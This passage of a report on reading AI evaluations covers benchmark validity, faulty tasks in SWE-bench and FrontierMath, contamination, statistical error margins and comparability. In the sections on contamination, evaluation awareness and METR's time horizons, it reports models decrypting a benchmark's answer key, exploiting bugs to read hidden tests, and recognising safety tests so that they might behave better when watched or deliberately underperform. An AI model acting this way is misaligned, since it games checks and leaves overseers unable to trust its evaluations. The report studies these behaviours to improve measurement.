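McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution. A developer that withholds a sensitive detail can earn credit for it only if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes the body's statement about it in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they at least know that someone outside the company has seen the detail.

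## Checking that the test measures what it claims

A developer can disclose every detail of a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the report on LedgerFix covers all ten items on the checklist and concludes that Model M is fairly good at bookkeeping. The reader still has to decide whether correcting 62% of 500 faulty accounts supports that conclusion.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, call this construct validity: the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the property the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" pose the same problem in AI models. A reader can make three checks:

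- Has the author defined the property? If LedgerFix's author defines it as correcting errors in a small firm's accounts, the score is no guide to how well Model M prepares a tax return.
- Do the tasks sample the property? Every LedgerFix task contains an error, but a bookkeeper also has to leave correct accounts alone. A model that always changes something could do well on the test and then damage good accounts.
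- Could a model score well or badly for some other reason? The marking script may reject "£1,250" because it expects "1250", or the model may have met the answers during training.

Benchmark authors can also use statistics to check whether a test measures the intended ability. Its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on tests of similar abilities than with scores on tests of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 AI benchmarks.

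### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark authors take this kind of care. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a specialist recorded how the authors defined the property, chose the tasks, scored the answers and defended their claims.

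Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

Sampling was weaker. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and 17.1% chose at least some tasks at random. Convenient data can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

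Many benchmark scores could also reflect something other than the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) used structured answer formats such as JSON, a computer-readable data format, and a model can give the right answer in the wrong format. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

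These percentages are approximate. Two specialists reviewed the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it can't show whether developers' own tests are better or worse.

Validity also depends on the claim. Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. Its creators wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not hide sound reasoning. But they also proposed the benchmark as a way to probe "informal reasoning", and success at school mathematics is much weaker evidence of that.

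### Faulty tasks

Even a well-designed benchmark can contain tasks whose answer key is wrong, or tests that reject correct work. In 2026, audits found such faults in three of the best-known benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software faults that programmers fixed in public projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the original repair. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove bad ones.

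SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't include. One checked the repair of three separate faults, although the description mentioned only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

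The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If correct answers always failed on those 82, a model that solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left about three points for further progress.

The true limit is higher, because many of the 82 tasks were extremely difficult rather than impossible. A model could pass by happening to name its function `get_annotation`, or by remembering the name from training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, at least 449 tasks were passable, or about 90%. Some of those successes probably came from memory, so the limit for a model that has never seen the answers is above 84%, but nobody knows by how much. A score of 87% is therefore a reason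 to look for contamination, but not proof of it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. AI agents under human supervision reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

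The calculation that gave a limit of 84% for SWE-bench Verified doesn't work for SWE-bench Pro. The engineers considered only 482 tasks (66%) sound, but the best model had passed 587 (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. One reason is that some faulty tests let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ratings firm Artificial Analysis had also already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Since faults can raise or lower a score, a reader can't correct it by subtracting the broken tasks.

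The third benchmark, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a higher final count of 147 out of 350 problems (42%), of which the June revision corrected 135 and removed 12.

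*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's news digest of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that models' scores rose after the correction but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A buyer choosing between two models would therefore have lost little by using the faulty version, but a forecaster or regulator who needed to know how much mathematics the models could do would have underestimated them.

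Experts had vetted both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so a statement that experts checked the tasks is only modestly reassuring. It is more reassuring if the publisher says how many tasks the checkers rejected and whether anyone has re-examined the tasks that strong models fail. Re-examining them takes less work now that AI models can do much of the search for errors.

### When the auditor's own models are on the benchmark

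OpenAI carried out both SWE-bench audits, and its models compete on both benchmarks. It could gain from discrediting a test on which a rival was ahead, or one that made its own progress look slow. It also chose which tasks to examine. OpenAI started the first audit from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores and to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those. For the second audit, it screened the public set with an automated filter and found lenient tests among the faults.

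None of this makes the findings wrong. The SWE-bench Verified tasks are public, so any programmer can confirm that a test requires a function name missing from the description. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and in July it retracted its advice. The individual faults are therefore well supported, but the overall percentages depend more on the company's judgement about what counts as broken. An audit by someone with no model on the benchmark would be most useful for checking those percentages and the tasks that OpenAI never examined closely.

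### Contamination

If a model's training data contained the test material, which is called contamination, its score partly measures what it memorized. Benchmarks built from public material are the most at risk because developers train models on much of the same material, so contamination can happen without any intention to cheat.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce details it should not have seen. For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the description, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A grading model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. In the cases rated most serious, another grader checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

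All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini produced wording from the description and the exact lines of the fix when given little more than a task's identification number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix after seeing a fragment of the description.

There are several other signs:

- The model solves tasks that are close to impossible without inside knowledge, as GPT-5.2 did.
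- Its written reasoning contains information from outside the task. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled in which version of the software a certain option had first appeared. The hidden tests required that option, but the description didn't ask for it.
- Its score falls on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops when researchers gave models fresh problems similar to those in GSM8K.
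- It does much better on public tasks than on secret ones, which is the comparison that Canada's guidance recommends.

A model that recites a fix has certainly seen it, but this doesn't show how many points it gained overall, and a model may have learned something useful from the answers even if it recites nothing. Fresh questions measure the effect on the score more directly, provided they are no harder than the old ones. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a whole fix, but the benchmark proved unreliable for other reasons.

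Benchmark authors can also try to prevent contamination. They can password-protect the files, keep some tasks secret, or add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training. The string works only if developers look for it. Even without contamination, as Bean and colleagues point out, developers who spend years trying to improve on one benchmark tend to keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Scores then rise faster than the underlying ability.

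A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved on it. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Another 16 attempts failed.

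### Models that recognise a test

The BrowseComp cases depended on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This is a bigger problem for safety evaluations than for most capability evaluations. A model that recognises a coding test still has to write working code to pass. But a test of whether a model deceives its users is only useful if the model would behave the same way with real users. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

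Testers measure a model's awareness of being tested in three main ways. The simplest is to count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, either in its answer or in any reasoning it writes out first. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

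Such rates depend on the test as well as the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The rate also depends on how outputs are graded. Heidari and colleagues had a language model score outputs from the open Olmo models. About 3–6% of the fully trained versions' outputs were scored as showing any awareness on a scale of 0 to 3, compared with well over half on a scale of 0 to 100. A reader should not compare rates from different reports without checking the test and the grading method.

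Counting mentions also misses models that recognise a test but don't mention it, so a second method is to ask them directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked whether each came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.89, which means it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest version did best.

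This method shows whether a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but the model may not make that distinction unprompted. The question may also make the model suspicious, and the model could answer dishonestly. The choice of real conversations and the overall mix of transcripts could change the ranking, because models tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use, whichever model was judging.

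The third method is to look inside the model. Heidari and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models, and every detector could distinguish test questions from real users' messages. The detectors' readings were almost unrelated to whether an answer mentioned a test. A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. For commercial models, only the developer or someone it gives access to can make this kind of measurement. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, has significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words.

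It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the experiments that Heidari and colleagues summarise have mixed results. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues found that models mentioned testing more often as training progressed. When they varied the models' reasoning, the models covertly broke rules less often if the reasoning included thoughts about a test. Part of the apparent safety improvement from training against covert behaviour may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more harmful requests on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted similar reasoning into several open models and found little effect on their benchmark results.

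An experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, is more worrying. Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Together, the experiments suggest that recognizing a test can inflate a model's safety score, but that the size of the effect varies widely between models and tests. A report should therefore measure the effect for the test in question.

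Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues rebuilt their software to imitate a real coding assistant, and on everyday tasks the models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use. They could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, because the task itself was unusual. This may be unavoidable when testing for dangers in situations that models have rarely or never encountered in real use. It matters less if a model would be just as likely to treat the real situation as a test, since the test would still predict its behaviour.

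Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a measure of the model's awareness of being tested next to every safety result. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator went further. It found that a leading model mentioned testing so often that the test results were unreliable, and it declined to assess the model's alignment.

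## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

A score can vary slightly even when the test is well built. If LedgerFix had contained a different 500 tasks of the same kind, Model M might have solved 300 or 320 instead of 310. A second run on the original tasks might also give a different score. A published score should therefore come with a margin of error. If it doesn't, readers can often work out a rough one themselves.

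### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts standard methods from other sciences to language-model tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, starts by assuming that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the tasks drawn and the score on the whole population. When each task earns one point or none, the formula is:

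standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 62% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.62 × 0.38/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 57.7% to 66.3%. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

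Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks. LedgerFix would need 2,000 tasks for a margin of 2.1 points, and with 100 tasks the margin would be 9.5 points.

If a test gives partial credit, the evaluator should replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the task scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Miller found that the report on the Llama 3 models used the p(1 − p) formula throughout, which tends to make the confidence intervals for partial-credit tests too wide.

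### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that each task is independent of the others. Suppose LedgerFix's author took the 500 tasks from the accounts of 100 firms, with five errors per firm. A model that misreads one firm's layout may fail all five tasks from that firm. In the extreme case, where the model always passes or fails all of a firm's tasks together, the test contains only 100 independent observations and the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

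Most cases are between those extremes. Miller's clustered standard error handles them by adding a term for how far the scores within each group move together:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S/n²)

SE is the ordinary standard error. To get S, the evaluator first subtracts the average score from each task's score. The evaluator then multiplies the two differences for every pair of tasks in the same group and adds up the products, counting each pair twice. If the results within groups are unrelated, S is close to zero and the ordinary formula holds.

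The adjustment can be large. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Running the test several times reduces only part of a score's variance. Some of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the rest comes from the model solving a task on one attempt and failing it on the next. Averaging over K runs divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs halve the variance, and further runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds in total. If roughly the same applied to LedgerFix,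 four runs would reduce the margin from 4.3 points to about 3.0, and it could not fall below about 2.5 without more tasks.

An evaluator who runs the same 500 tasks four times should average the four results for each task and calculate the standard error from those 500 averages. A common mistake is to treat the four runs as 2,000 independent results, which would give a margin of 2.1 points.

Turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also make all the runs agree, but Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. A model that would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. Scores would therefore vary more from task to task. In Miller's example, the part of the variance that reruns can't remove triples.

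### Comparing 62% with 59%

Suppose a rival, Model N, scores 59% on the same 500 tasks. A reader who has only the two scores can calculate the standard error of the gap as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors: √(2.17² + 2.20²), or about 3.1 points. The 95% margin is about 6.1 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be luck.

But both models took the same test, and they probably found many of the same tasks hard. A paired comparison uses this information:

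standard error of the gap = √(SE_M² + SE_N² − 2r × SE_M × SE_N)

The correlation r measures how closely the two models' results agree from task to task. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points and the margin to 2.7. The interval for the gap is then 0.3 to 5.7 points, which excludes zero.

The task counts show why pairing helps. These results would produce a correlation of about 0.8:

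| | Model N solved | Model N failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model M solved | 278 | 32 |
| Model M failed | 17 | 173 |

The models had the same result on 451 tasks, so the whole gap between their scores comes from the other 49. Model M did better on 32 of those and Model N did better on 17. If the models had been tested on different sets of tasks, one might have been given easier tasks.

The conclusion holds only if the correlation is above about 0.75. At 0.5, the margin would be 4.3 points and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the two headline scores, so a publisher who claims that one model beats another should report the paired margin or release the results for each task.

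Even with a correlation of 0.8, the evidence for Model M is modest. The true gap could be as small as 0.3 points, which would hardly justify paying more for it. A test of this size would also detect a true gap of 3 points only about 58% of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take about 830 tasks. Miller reaches a similar figure from different assumptions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

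Running a test more times also makes it possible to detect smaller gaps between scores, especially when the test is small. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.5. None of these calculations is valid if the developer ran the test many times and published only the best result.

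### Three successes in ten attempts

Long, expensive tests are often run only a few times. In April 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which gave results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI gave no confidence interval for either result.

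The ordinary formula is unreliable for samples this small. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at roughly 30%. The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every success rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of from the observed rate.

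| Version of Mythos Preview | Completed attacks | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap heavily, even though the success rate appears to have doubled. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. That would be expensive because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

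Some conclusions don't depend on a precise rate. Three completions are enough to show that the earlier version could carry out the whole simulated attack, and an official worried about worst cases may not need to know much more. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. The newer version completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

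Partial progress can also be more informative than a count of completions. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI's chart shades the area between each model's best and worst runs. The shading is useful, but it isn't a confidence interval, because the range between best and worst tends to widen as the number of runs grows, while a confidence interval narrows.

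### When the tasks are not a random sample

The Wilson intervals describe repeated attacks on one simulated network, and can't show how often the model would succeed against a different one. The standard error for LedgerFix covers the choice of tasks, but only by assuming that the tasks are a random sample, which they rarely are. LedgerFix's author made up 500 tasks, with no list of all bookkeeping errors to draw from, so a critic could reasonably object that the margin of 4.3 points assumes random sampling that never took place.

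The uncertainty of a score depends partly on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's document AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the broader set of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it accounts only for random variation in the model's answers, and it needs no assumption about where the questions came from. The interval for generalized accuracy must also account for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

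Most users want generalized accuracy. A bookkeeping firm cares about LedgerFix's 500 invented accounts only as a guide to its own. For that firm, the calculated margin is best treated as a minimum, because it shows only how much the score might change with other tasks of the same kind, and the firm's accounts may differ in ways the author never considered. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, likewise says that larger tests and tighter intervals improve the estimate for the benchmark's own kind of question but do not show whether the score carries over to other formats or to real use.

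A minimum estimate of uncertainty is still useful for rejecting weak claims. If chance could explain the gap between two models even under the optimistic assumption of random sampling, the publisher has no good basis for saying that one is better.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the results. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simple averages. The method requires more assumptions about the data, although evaluators can check some of them.

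It also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table tasks, their answers to the same question varied less between runs than on the logic tasks, but their scores varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table tasks and from extra runs on the logic tasks.

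### Errors made by an automated scorer

So far the calculations have assumed correct marking. On LedgerFix, a language model graded the 120 written explanations and passed 60 of them. Suppose the evaluator has experts mark a sample of the same explanations and finds that the grader fails 10% of the good ones (its false-negative rate) and passes 20% of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). The share that passed is then a mixture of good explanations that the grader recognised and bad ones that it let through. Working backwards gives the true share:

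true share = (observed share − false-positive rate)/(1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

In this example, the share of explanations that should have passed is (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or about 43%. That is only about 51 explanations, so Model M's total falls from 62% to about 60%.

The correction has its own uncertainty, because the evaluator has only estimated the error rates. If the experts' sample contained 50 bad explanations and the grader passed 10 of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 11% to 33%. Over that range, the corrected number of good explanations could be from 36 to 59, before allowing for any other uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore combines the uncertainty from the test and from the experts' sample in a single interval. It treats the human marks as correct, so mistakes by the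 experts would carry over into the result.

False positives distort a measured rate most when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged responses will be harmless.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the experts' sample. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check automated scoring on a representative sample. A grader may be more lenient towards models from its own family, so an evaluator comparing two models should measure the grader's error rates separately for each. If the grader is biased, running more tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong score.

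### Uncertainty outside the error bars

Some of the largest uncertainties come from choices that evaluators make after the runs. The clearest example is METR's time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model should complete half the time, not how long the model can work alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

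chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 70 minutes.

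To get an interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, of the tasks within them and of the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The intervals are wide because few of the tasks are long. According to METR (2026), which introduced the current set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, with estimates for the rest.

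The intervals don't account for mistakes in the method or for most alternatives to it. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices would affect the results. In June, METR encountered another problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

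| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Does the interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction | Yes |
| The penalty that METR removed in March | Removing it lowered values by up to 20% | No |
| The shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves give values up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting for them might lower values by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | No |
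| How to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | No |

The shape of the fitted curve can cause a model's score to fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses the 50% line later.

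METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, and most of the alternatives it tried in March gave results inside the existing intervals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, counting cheating differently moved the estimate outside its interval. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs the model exploited bugs to find out what a task's hidden tests contained, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

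An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and no task in the set is longer than 30 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A headline quoting "11.3 hours" with its interval would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that a different scoring rule could make the figure more than 20 times as large.

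The best way to show this kind of uncertainty is to publish the result under each reasonable choice, as METR did here. AISI did something similar for its February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It recalculated the figure without each model in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. AISI also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and this check doesn't help with that shortage.

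Readers often miss these limits even when an evaluator publishes them. In a January post from METR (2026), one of the main contributors to the original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### How often results carry an interval

Many published scores have no uncertainty interval. The best available count is still from Bean and colleagues' review, where 16.0% of academic papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

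Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests, with Llama 3's report as a notable exception. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) rated nine cybersecurity benchmarks and gave most of them low marks for reliability, a category that includes repeated runs, standard errors and confidence intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that results from tests marked by a language model are typically reported without a confidence interval.

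NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. But a reported interval can still be wrong. Miller concluded that Llama 3's intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they were calculated without accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

When a report gives only a score and the number of tasks, a reader can use the first formula in this section to estimate a rough margin of error. For a more exact calculation, the reader needs to know which tasks each model solved on each run and which tasks belong together. A developer could publish this information as a table of passes and failures, with code numbers in place of the questions if the test has to stay secret.

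## Deciding whether two scores can be compared

The margin of error for the gap between Models M and N assumed that both were tested on LedgerFix under the same conditions. Published comparisons often don't meet that assumption. One table may combine results from several evaluators who used different software and settings, and the gap between two models' scores then reflects differences in testing as well as differences between the models.

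A reader can check six conditions in order: both scores should come from the same task version, scoring rule, harness, effort and budget, safeguards, and range of dates. Tasks come first because if they differ, it hardly matters whether the harness was the same. If two scores fail a condition, each may still be useful, but the reader can't attribute the gap between them to the models alone.

### The same tasks and the same scoring rule

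The Intelligence Index from the ratings firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one number, and the firm often changes the tests. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with version 4.0 because the firm had deliberately made the index harder.

Smaller updates also affect whether two scores can be compared. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reported a score of 61 for the model. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers and updated one test, after which Opus 5 scored 63. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered, added tests of office work and long documents, and gave more weight to secret tasks. Within days, it also replaced a banking test and moved to a new version of a coding test.

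These changes also affected the gaps between models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores from version 4.1.1 of the index, with 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra. On version 4.3, both scored 53. A buyer who took Fable's score from the older version and Astra's from the newer one would see Fable ahead by almost 13 points, although its lead was 4.5 points on the older version and zero on the newer one. Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the index in a gallery of models, records the date of each data pull, and his software checks the index version before updating a score.

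The scoring rule can differ even when the tasks are the same. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on its launch page, where the results table labels this a "partial score" on the "offline set", the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Partial scoring gives credit for unfinished tasks. If every task had five steps and a model always completed four, it would score 80% with partial credit and 0% without it. Comparing the 72.6% with a score of 20.6% quoted for full completion on OSWorld 2.0 therefore doesn't show how much models have improved. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but an office that has to finish the incomplete tasks by hand also needs the full-completion rate.

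The same page also gives a fairer comparison, in which Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset with the same partial scoring. For Claude's scores, OpenAI used the benchmark's official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card.

### The same harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

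A model does badly at such games if it forgets what it has learned, and the harness controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to this harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on the next turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

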